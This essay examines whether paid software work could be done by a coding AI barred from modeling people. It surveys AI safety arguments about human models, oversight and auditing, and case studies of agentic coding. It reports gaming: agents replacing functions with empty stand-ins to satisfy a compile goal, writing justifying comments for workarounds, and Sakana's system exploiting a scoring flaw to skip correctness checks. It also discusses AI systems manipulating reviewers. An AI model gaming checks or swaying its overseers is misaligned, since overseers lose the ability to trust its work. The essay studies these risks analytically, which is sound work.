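# Can commercial software engineering be done without modeling users and organizations?

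## What it means to bar a coding AI from modeling people

Commercial software engineering is the paid work of writing, changing and maintaining programs, mostly for people who will never read the code. AI systems now do part of this work. The leading commercial systems are all general coding AIs, meaning large language models that companies have adapted to programming. Many run as coding agents, which read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until the task appears done. A large language model learns by predicting enormous quantities of human writing, and in doing so it also learns a good deal about people, because their wishes, excuses and misunderstandings appear throughout the text.

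Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, propose building powerful systems that work on technical problems and contain no model of human minds. A restricted coding AI is a hypothetical application of this idea to software. It would write programs, but its developers would have kept it from acquiring a model of human minds. Nearly all the experiments that bear on its prospects withhold some information from a general language model, which is different from testing a model that couldn't use information about people.

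### The definition of a human model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the term "human models" and argued for caution about them. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Because human values are hard to write down, much safety research has the AI learn them from what people say they want, how they behave and what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call the results human models. They also use the term for attempts to model or imitate other aspects of human thought and behavior, even when the aim isn't to capture preferences.

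They distinguish these models from what people would want on reflection. A human model captures a procedure for evaluating preferences, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with little time and incomplete information. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. Even if it predicted every answer correctly, it could lead a system to pursue the wrong outcomes, because people sometimes approve of things they have misunderstood.

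The definition of a human model needs to be slightly wider for software, because a coding system may learn to model people without being designed to. The wider definition covers anything inside an AI system that represents what people believe, want, approve of or will do, whether its developers built it in or the system learned it. An expectation that a late report will annoy the finance director counts as a human model, but a database column of job titles does not.

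### Audits and bugs

The main argument for leaving human models out is that it makes a system's output easier to judge by inspection. Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system, and in tests on invented city data the system produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that the city's trust should depend on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, but if it does, the system may have partly optimized the design to appeal to its judges. A bad design that looks good may then be easier for the system to find than a good one.

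They put this in terms of conditional probability: an output that looks good to people is more likely to be good if the system's knowledge is about transit than if it is about what looks good to people. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the outputs and the auditors' judgment (how much one reveals about the other), which makes the audit less independent. Similarly, an exam is a weaker test of a student who has studied past papers instead of the subject.

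Leaving out human models only partly removes the problem. Engineers who reject a strange design, debug the system and try again are selecting, over many rounds, for systems whose faults they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this and argue only that this selection pressure is weaker than in a system that optimizes against its own model of its judges.

In software, the auditor is usually a colleague who reviews a change before it goes into the product. Programmers also have test suites, which transit planners mostly lack. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Winning over the reviewer does not make a failing test pass, so the audit argument is weaker for code. But people also write the tests, and where the tests cover little, the reviewer is the only check.

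The other main argument is that engineers could have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, and Kumar and Garrabrant think such bugs are worse the more the system's knowledge concerns human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign in the objective of a system designed to solve puzzles produces bad puzzle-solving, while the same bug in a system with an accurate encoding of human values produces something much nastier. They add that a good psychological model can predict what people will overlook, which makes it easier to hack into systems people believe to be secure, hide activity and manipulate people. Outsiders could also threaten the things that the encoded values favor. They conclude that, whatever the overall risk from bugs, the very worst outcomes look more likely when a system has been learning about people.

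Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two lesser worries, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself suffer, and that a system that predicts human reasoning might develop agent-like parts with their own aims. The two writers think the second worry adds only a small risk. None of these arguments rests on an experiment or was meant to be decisive.

### STEM AI and its usefulness

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a concrete version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then inspect its internals with transparency tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. Without complex models of human behavior, the system should be far less able to trick its makers. But Hubinger noted that a model reasoning only about the sandbox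 can still create another model that reasons about the world outside it. For example, if someone asks a restricted coding AI for a program that recommends films, any good answer will contain a model of the viewers.

Hubinger judged each of his eleven proposals partly on whether the finished system could do the economically valuable work that people want from advanced AI. This is one of STEM AI's biggest weaknesses, since confining a system to technical problems could massively limit its uses. However, he suggested that solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, might bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI would, and a developer who wanted only those gains might not need the other uses. He also noted a drawback that those gains would not remove, which is that a system that cannot think about humans cannot help researchers align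 later AI systems with them.

The answer works for protein folding because a protein folds the same way no matter who is asking. His examples don't include programming. Programmers work with technical material, but a customer decides whether the result is right.

A looser form of confinement is already common. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes narrowing an AI by training it on a limited dataset for one task, or by distilling it from a general model (training a smaller model to reproduce part of what the larger one does). Developers can also restrict the actions it can take. Bengio and colleagues think such systems might be safe to operate if these limits make the risk of losing control small enough, though they grant that some risk remains. These methods limit an AI's abilities in general rather than its knowledge of people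 specifically, so a small coding model distilled from a general one might well retain some of what the larger model learned about people.

### What human oversight teaches a system

The best-developed objection to the program comes from a February 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah argues that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. Feedback on results can contain almost no information about humans, as when it reports only whether a bridge stayed up. Feedback on the process by which a system reached its result contains more, because nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgment, and a system supervised this way will learn what its supervisors like to see. A developer who insists on no human models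 must therefore give up process supervision, which Shah thinks could add greatly to safety.

Garrabrant accepted the mechanism. He had pressed the point during the conversation, and Shah said he had not appreciated it at the start. They disagreed about what to do with it, largely because they trusted oversight to different degrees. Shah also thought the effect would vary with the task. In physics, process feedback might multiply the human information in the system by ten, a figure he said he had made up. In sales or marketing it might add one percent, because those tasks already involve so much information about people. Where programming falls between these two depends on the software. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, is close to physics, while an invoicing system is much closer to sales.

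By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had also changed. He now cared most about whether an overseer could look inside a system and tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that manipulates its overseer from one that models the overseer for legitimate purposes. If he is right, the only enforceable rule is one that bars human modeling altogether. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He mostly accepted the safety case for a technical AI somewhat smarter than people, but at far higher levels of ability he feared such an AI more than the alternatives, because a system seeking resources would have reason to study humans and could do so quickly.

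Garrabrant and Shah both thought the approach unlikely to succeed, but Garrabrant wanted it explored because he was not satisfied with the other plans either. A reader of Bensinger's transcript asked why AI companies would adopt such methods instead of whatever gives the best results most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant had taken those incentives for granted. Coding is one of the largest sources of AI revenue, so a company that gave up human models would risk one of its main businesses. If a restricted coding AI could do the paid work, its revenue could fund the safety proposal. Otherwise, that revenue would go to companies that ignored the proposal.

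### One ticket and what a programmer must know

Software teams commonly record their work as tickets, short written requests in a shared list. Suppose a ticket from a wholesaler with several branches and its own invoicing program reads, in full, "Let managers export overdue invoices". A programmer needs six kinds of knowledge to carry it out well.

| Sort of knowledge | What it amounts to for this ticket |
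|---|---|
| The ticket | Some group called managers should be able to export the invoices that are overdue |
| The existing code | Each invoice record has a due date and an unpaid balance; the customer list already has an export button; pages check a user's role before they open |
| Technical facts | How to write a file that spreadsheet programs open correctly; how time zones affect which day an invoice falls due |
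| Company policy | Whether "overdue" begins the day after the due date or after a grace period; whether a disputed or part-paid invoice counts |
| Organization | Whether "managers" are branch heads, account managers or anyone with staff; whose invoices each of them may see |
| Purpose | Whether they want the list for phoning late payers, reporting to the board or handing debts to a collection agency |

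Little in the first three rows involves anyone's mind. Policy and organization are facts about the company, and once somebody has written them down, a program can apply them. It can apply the rule "unpaid thirty days after the due date" without modeling the person who chose thirty. Purpose does concern what people want, and it settles details that the ticket leaves out. Staff who phone late payers need contact names and numbers, a board needs totals, and a collection agency needs legal names and probably should not receive the sales team's private notes. Knowing the purpose lets a programmer supply the right columns without asking, but the programmer can still build the export without it if someone lists the columns first. Kumar and Garrabrant identified the general difficulty that, without human models, somebody must turn vague tasks into exact ones.

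The rows are less tidy in practice. The code may already contain a "manager" role that somebody created years ago so that shift supervisors could approve refunds. A programmer who assumes that only managers have this role will mistakenly give shift supervisors access to the company's debtor list, and every test may still pass.

### Three strengths of the bar

Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modeling as nearly all-or-nothing, to be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. Shah preferred a scale from zero to ten. For coding, it helps to mark three points on that scale, because an AI might be able to do paid work at some of them but not others.

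The weakest bar withholds information about the particular client. The AI may know what invoices are for and how managers tend to behave, but it sees none of this wholesaler's emails, meetings or past complaints. Like a contractor on the first morning, it can guess that "overdue" means past the due date, and the guess will often be right because it draws on general knowledge of businesses and people. The AI must still be allowed to read the codebase, including any traces of the client in it, or it could not change existing software at all. Experimenters can easily imitate this condition by leaving client information out of a prompt. The bar does little for safety in the 2019 essay's sense, since the system can still predict what a reviewer will approve.

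A stronger bar removes general psychology, meaning any account of how people reason, decide and react. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues for a partial version in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. He wants lawmakers to keep research in neuroscience and behavioral economics out of training data, including work on loss aversion, anchoring and the framing of choices. His target is chatbots that manipulate consumers and voters. He admits that an AI might work out the same weaknesses from the way people communicate. A model trained without papers on loss aversion would still be trained on text in which many people complain about losses. One reader of the Garrabrant and Shah transcript suggested a ceiling instead: an AI with the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited skill at physical tasks. Under a full ban on psychology, a coding AI could apply the finance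 department's definition of "overdue", but it would not expect a branch head to be embarrassed to phone a customer who paid yesterday.

The strictest bar rules out even a minimal model of a person choosing words or examples, which ordinary reading depends on. Suppose the ticket came with a sample invoice that is thirty-one days late and should appear in the export. A human programmer will suspect a thirty-day rule, because there is no other obvious reason to pick thirty-one. An AI with no model of the person who chose the sample can conclude only that the program must export that invoice, and a program that exports every invoice in the database would meet that requirement. Garrabrant's argument about policing the line supports this bar more than any other, but this bar also takes the most away from a programmer.

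Even a design for an engineering-only AI may not fully bar it from modeling people. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only create devices such as computer programs, each with a theory of how it works, so that ordinary non-AI software can check proofs of its safety. Worden still gives the AI a common ground with its user, meaning the physical, social and mental facts that people in a conversation share, because it has to discuss with the user what the device should do. The problem he tried on existing AI services hardly needs common ground. The program must compute the area of a circle that crosses the x axis at *a* and *b* and the y axis at *c*. The answer is π(*Y*² + (*a* − *b*)²/4), where *Y* = (*c*² + *ab*)/2*c*, regardless of who asks or why. The invoice ticket has no such answer until somebody at the wholesaler decides what "overdue" means.

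## The case that paid programming can be done from specifications alone

One view of restricted coding AIs is that much paid programming resembles Worden's circle problem, or would if somebody wrote the request down properly. On this view, a programmer needs a specification, which describes how the software must behave in enough detail to check a program against it. Knowing the people behind the specification might save time, but the programmer can do the work without that knowledge.

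### Correctness relative to a specification

The view goes back to attempts to put programming on a mathematical footing. The British computer scientist Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which programmers now call a Hoare triple. P is a precondition, Q is a program and R is a postcondition, which describes the result. The triple means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. A very small example is:

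x ≥ 0 {x := x + 1} x ≥ 1

Here the program adds one to x. We can check the triple by replacing x with x + 1 in the postcondition and seeing whether the precondition guarantees the result. The substitution gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is true whenever x ≥ 0, so the triple holds. The substitution relies on Hoare's axiom of assignment, by which anything that is to be true of x after the assignment must be true beforehand of the expression assigned to x.

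Loops take more work. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with q counting the subtractions and r holding what remains:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

If x is 17 and y is 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3. Hoare wanted to show that for any non-negative whole numbers, when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The equation is true just before the loop, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q whenever y ≤ r. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means r is smaller than y. Hoare's full proof has twelve lines, each applying an axiom, a lemma or a rule to earlier lines. Software can check such a proof without information about who wants to divide two numbers or why.

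The example also shows how a program can meet its specification and still be useless. If y is zero, the loop never ends, because subtracting zero leaves r unchanged. The triple still holds, because it specifies a result only for runs that finish. Hoare therefore described the property he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

He also thought that a program's most important property was whether it accomplished its user's intentions. His method applies if somebody can express those intentions as assertions about the values of variables. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, likewise argued that programming belonged to mathematics, and separated the work into two stages. According to a blog post by egdaylight, Dijkstra later used the name "the Pleasantness Problem", with some misgiving, for the first stage, which goes from an informal problem to a formal specification.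 He took the second stage, from specification to program, more seriously. Under the specifications-only view, a restricted coding AI would do only the second stage.

### Lehman's three classes of program

In 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman sorted programs by how they relate to the world outside the computer. In one of his categories, the S-program, a specification completely defines the program. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) gives his examples, which include finding the lowest common multiple of two integers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The programmer's only real concern is solving the problem as stated, and later changes may make the program faster or clearer but must not alter its answers.

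A P-program solves a problem that can only be solved approximately in practice. The rules of chess are exact, and a program could find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end. No computer can finish that search, so a chess program takes shortcuts, and people judge it by how well it plays. An E-program mechanizes a human activity and becomes part of it. Lehman's examples include operating systems, inventory management and stock trading, and the wholesaler's invoicing program is another. People change their habits once they start using an E-program, and the new habits lead them to request further changes to the program.

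A restricted coding AI would have few customers if it were suited only to S-programs. But Lehman also made a claim that greatly helps the specifications-only view. Adrian Colyer's *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary of the 1980 paper, quotes him as holding that developers can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module can be written as an S-program. An invoicing system would then consist of parts such as "given these invoices, this date and this grace period, return the ones that are overdue", and a programmer could write each part without knowing anything about the wholesaler. The claim does not specify who would divide the program. Lehman also regarded the modules as complete and correct only for the moment, since the world around them keeps changing.

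Most software spending goes to programs that already exist. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) put maintenance at about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977. The figure is very old, and it includes new features as well as repairs because he counted every change after the first version as maintenance. Still, an existing program can itself serve as a specification. Years of decisions about what users need may have gone into it, but a programmer who has to reproduce its behavior in another language can take those decisions as given.

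### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest well-documented example is Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. People download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun crashed and leaked memory because its code sometimes released memory too early, twice or never. The compiler for Rust, a rival language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

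In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described how agents rewrote all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code in Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore partly an advertisement, though it is unusually frank about mistakes.

The old Zig code and Bun's test suite served as the specification. The Zig code recorded what Bun did in every case. Programmers had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against either version. On one Linux system, the suite held 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

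Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents also traced every field in Bun's data structures to work out how long each field's memory had to last. After a trial on three files, about 50 automated workflows carried out the port. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At peak, about 64 agents ran at once.

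According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced a full draft in about two days, but none of it compiled. They then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. When the complete test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with no test deleted or skipped.

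At Anthropic's list prices, the computation cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. That excludes Sumner's time and the years of work behind the test suite. He thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but said the team would never have spent that year, so the port didn't replace work that somebody would otherwise have paid for.

Sumner made the main decisions. He chose Rust over C++ and over stricter rules for writing Zig, decided to convert everything at once, and asked for Rust that closely resembled the old code so that his team could still maintain it. He also watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When he wanted every part of the program to compile, some agents did this by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Agents also began to write long comments justifying their workarounds.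 Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

The finished port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version that the agents used omits that code from released builds. As a result, a step that updated web pages during development worked in debugging builds but was missing from the released product. In another case, the agents left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, which exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

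Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a program on a variety of cases and then believe it will always work. The same complaint applies to a suite with more than a million checks. But once somebody had noticed a fault, the old code usually determined the right behavior. When the Rust version crashed on text with an odd number of bytes, the team made it ignore the last byte, as the Zig version had, without having to find out what users would prefer.

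The Rust version is in wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Sumner reports that version 1.4.0, then still in preview, fixes 128 bugs and is two to five percent faster on several common tasks. In one test of 2,000 consecutive builds, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609, partly because of fixes the team made after the port.

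### A C compiler checked against GCC

The Bun agents translated existing code, but agents in another Anthropic project wrote a program from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for C, the language of most operating systems. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then new, and had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99 percent of most standard compiler test suites.

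Those suites were one part of the specification. Another was GCC, an established free compiler, which supplied correct results that nobody had to write down. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they were all working on one enormous task, so every agent met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore had GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files and the new compiler do the rest. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its share correctly; if it failed, the fault lay somewhere in that share, and handing more of those files to GCC narrowed the search. Different agents could then fix bugs that showed up in different files.

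Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he asked for compatibility with GCC, support for several processors and a particular internal form for programs. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He wrote that the check on the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, or they would solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones late in the project, he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes. He also gave some agents separate jobs, such as removing duplicated code or criticizing the design.

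The agents failed at several things that the specification covered clearly. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC for that part. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix limitations like these and only partly succeeded. Knowing more about users would not have shrunk the 16-bit code, so these failures reflect the model's weakness at engineering and don't count against the specifications-only view.

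A C compiler is a favorable case, however, because C has a published standard and tests developed over decades. Carlini built his to test what AI could do, and few customers would pay for a slower version of a free program. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, relayed a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner expected AI to take over manual rewriting and translation, which he considered a large category of engineering work. He also thought that automating implementation made design and stewardship more important.

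### Migrations inside a company

Companies already pay for large amounts of such rewriting, usually because an old component or data format has reached its limits. Google's advertising business used 32-bit numbers to identify things such as customers and campaigns, and it was going to run out of numbers. Engineers had to find each place in the code that assumed 32 bits and change it to 64. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov, Sjövall et al., 2025) describes 39 of these migrations, which three developers carried out over twelve months.

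The specification was almost trivial: the identifiers should have 64 bits and everything else should work as before. Software located the places that might need changing, a language model proposed edits, and automatic builds and tests filtered them. The developers then reviewed and corrected the remaining edits and sent them to the teams that owned the code. The model generated about 69 percent of the 93,574 edits that were made to the code. The developers estimated, from memory and not from a controlled comparison, that the whole job took half as long as earlier migrations by hand. Even by that estimate, people still needed half as much time as before, although the goal was clear from the start.

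Unlike the compiler, the migration to 64-bit identifiers was ordinary corporate work that Google had to do anyway. Developers didn't need to consider what advertisers wanted. They still had to decide whether each doubtful match was one of the identifiers, and the owners of each piece of code had to accept the change. Maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every test, but they have fewer reasons to reject a migration because it isn't supposed to change what the software does.

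### Optimization against a score

In some jobs, the specification is a test for valid answers and a score to maximize or minimize. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system for such jobs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores the results, then puts the best versions into the prompts for the next round.

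Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. A simulator replayed past workloads and measured how much capacity each candidate rule left stranded, for instance when a machine had run out of memory but still had free processors. Google reported that the winning rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened the training by one percent. Even small percentages are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, and neither task required information about what a person had meant.

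The score people chose didn't include everything they cared about. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. A restricted coding AI could satisfy those preferences by producing short, ordinary code if someone told it to.

A faulty score is a worse problem. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made programs for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that some of the programs did not achieve these speedups, and Sakana conceded that its system had exploited a flaw in the scoring code to avoid the check for correct answers. Removing the system's models of people would not prevent this, because an automated search can find a flaw in a scoring program without modeling the person who wrote it.

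### Code with machine-checked proofs

Proof is a stricter check than tests or scores. A programmer writes preconditions and postconditions in a language such as Dafny, Verus or Lean, and the AI must supply a program and enough of a proof for an automatic checker to accept the program. An accepted program meets these conditions for every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. In 1969, Hoare expected proofs to become worthwhile as the cost of programming errors rose, but he admitted that they were still difficult even for very good programmers and suited only simple programs.

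Language models have made formally verified programs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general language models to write verified code for them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The problems differed between the languages, so the gaps don't only reflect how hard each language is. On an easier task in Dafny, where the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. These results date from September 2025, and coding models have improved considerably since, so current success rates are probably higher.

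The researchers also gave the models ordinary English descriptions of what each program was for, but this did not significantly improve performance over formal specifications alone. Most of the tasks were small functions, though, and most commercial software has no formal specification because writing one is expensive.

### The workers were general coding AIs

Every system in these examples ran on a general language model, which can model the people who instruct it. The examples therefore show that the tasks came with stated goals, but they can't show that a restricted coding AI would have reached them. Even in the experiment with English descriptions, where some information was withheld, the models could still interpret a function's name as a human reader would.

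The general models probably did use their ability to model people. Sumner's instructions were conversational, and the porting guide came out of a long discussion in ordinary English. Carlini let each agent choose its next task, and the agents usually picked whatever seemed most obvious. A restricted coding AI might need someone to specify the order of work and which shortcuts are acceptable. The empty stand-in functions, which met the literal request that the code compile, suggest how that could go wrong. But a general model wrote them, so the ability to model people hadn't prevented the mistake, and a more exact instruction corrected it.

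A coding AI without human models might have been easier to supervise in one respect. It could still have written an empty function, but it would have been less able to make one sound reasonable. The agents' long comments defending workarounds were addressed to whoever would read the code. Sumner doesn't claim that the agents were trying to win over a reviewer, and they may only have been imitating how programmers write. Still, a plausible excuse for bad code is the kind of output that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

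Translating between programming languages doesn't by itself require a model of people. Compilers do it without one, and Sumner wanted the Rust version of Bun to look as though a mechanical translator had produced it. He also wanted his colleagues to be able to maintain the result, but he turned that concern into a rule about staying close to the old code, which an AI could follow without knowing any of them. But he decided to port Bun in the first place because he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes and felt that the team owed its users something better than endless repairs.

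## The case that programming depends on understanding users and organizations

Sumner's agents didn't have to work out what Bun should do, because the old version already did it. Many software engineers regard working out what software should do as the hard part of the job. They think a programmer who doesn't understand the users or the organization that will run the software is likely to build the wrong thing, however good the code is. They reached this view by watching human programmers, decades before language models existed.

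### Essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and later taught computer science at the University of North Carolina. His paper *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties come from the nature of software, which requires a programmer to work out a precise structure of interdependent data, relationships and algorithms. The accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward programming languages and slow machines. Brooks took the terms from Aristotle, and "accidental" here doesn't mean "by chance".

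Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had removed only accidental difficulties. High-level languages, for example, let programmers stop thinking about the registers and bits of a particular machine, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The share of effort spent on accidental tasks limits such gains. If that share is *a*, eliminating the tasks completely makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. When *a* is one half, the work goes twice as fast, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near that high. He gave no measurements to support this belief, but other researchers have since timed developers at work.

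Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. He wrote that "the clients do not know what they want". They usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and they have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even a client who asks for software that works just like the old paper system doesn't want exactly that. Brooks also claimed that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it, even with engineers helping them. He concluded that software builders help clients most by drawing the requirements out of them over many rounds. He recommended prototypes, which perform the main functions but ignore exceptions and invalid inputs, so that clients can see what they have asked for.

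Brooks accepted that program verification was powerful, but he thought that much of the work of building a program was debugging the specification. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. He was also skeptical of "automatic programming", in which software generates a program from a statement of the problem. It worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts have explicit rules for choosing a method, but he found it hard to imagine how it could extend to ordinary software. Language models have extended it a long way, as Carlini's compiler shows, so Brooks underestimated what machines would do with a clear statement of a problem. But his claim that such a statement is hard to get doesn't depend on that forecast.

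However, much of what Brooks called essential has little to do with people. He named complexity, invisibility, conformity and changeability as the four sources of essential difficulty. Programs are complex because they have enormous numbers of possible states, and invisible because no drawing captures them as a floor plan captures a building. Both would make programming difficult even without users. Conformity means software must fit interfaces and institutions that different people designed differently for no deep reason. A programmer can learn an arbitrary file format or tax form without knowing what its designer was thinking. Of the four, changeability depends most on users, who keep asking for changes, as they do with Lehman's E-programs. A restricted coding AI could in principle handle much of the essential difficulty and still be poor at deciding what to build.

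Brooks also described customers who stopped insisting on software that suited them. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s repeatedly found that companies would not use off-the-shelf packages for payroll or inventory because their needs were too specialized. By the 1980s such packages were selling widely. Brooks thought the reason was the falling price of computers, since neither the packages nor the companies' needs had changed much. The buyer of a $2 million machine in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not, and changed the company's payroll procedures to fit the package. Some customers might likewise adapt to what a restricted coding AI produced if it were cheap enough. But general coding AIs are making custom software cheaper too, which gives customers less reason to accept a poor fit.

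### Naur's theory in the programmer's head

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further than Brooks by questioning whether anyone could write down everything a programmer needs. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers are mainly building a theory of the matter at hand, and that the code and documents are by-products. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, where a person who has a theory can do something intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world and why each part is the way it is, and can see how to fit a requested change into the existing design.

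*Holding A Theory*, a post on the blog codepoetics, concludes that for Naur the theory exists only in the programmers' minds and the program is "a sort of dead residue". The blogger had first taken Naur to mean that a program embodies its programmers' theory, before rereading his essay.

Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler. Group A had written it for one computer, and group B wanted to extend the language slightly and run the compiler on another computer. Group B received the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice. Its members were capable and highly motivated. Yet in several major cases they ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity and power. Group A saw the trouble immediately and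 suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. When members of group A saw it again about ten years later, they could still make out the original structure, but the additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program decays when people modify it without understanding its theory. He also thought nobody could rebuild the theory from the documents alone, and that a new team would often do better to discard the old code and start again.

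The story is an anecdote about human teams, and it supports the need for human models less than it may seem to. The members of group B could understand people as well as anyone, but they didn't know why the compiler was structured as it was, which is technical knowledge. A coding AI that has only the code and the documents is in much the same position, whether it is general or restricted. Naur's argument is relevant to human models only when a program's theory includes people. The theory of the wholesaler's invoicing program does, because the program was designed partly around what the staff were trying to do with it.

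### Interviews on seventeen large projects

Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe looked for broader evidence in *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). They interviewed the staff of 17 large projects at nine companies. They then analyzed the answers at several levels, from the thinking of individual designers up to the behavior of teams and whole organizations. Three problems kept damaging productivity and quality:

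- Few people on a project knew much about the application, meaning the activity that the software was for.
- Requirements changed during the work and conflicted with one another.
- Communication between the people involved was slow or broke down.

One participant told them that "writing code isn't the problem, understanding the problem is the problem."

The software engineer Ralph Johnson summarized the study on a wiki, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*. He wrote that most of the systems were military, and a typical one took hundreds of people five years or more. Many projects relied on one or two senior engineers for the overall design. On about a third of the projects, one such engineer had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues sometimes credited that person with saving the project. These engineers stood out because they knew much more about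 the application than their colleagues did. One interviewee estimated that somebody had spent a hundred million dollars to put that knowledge in his head.

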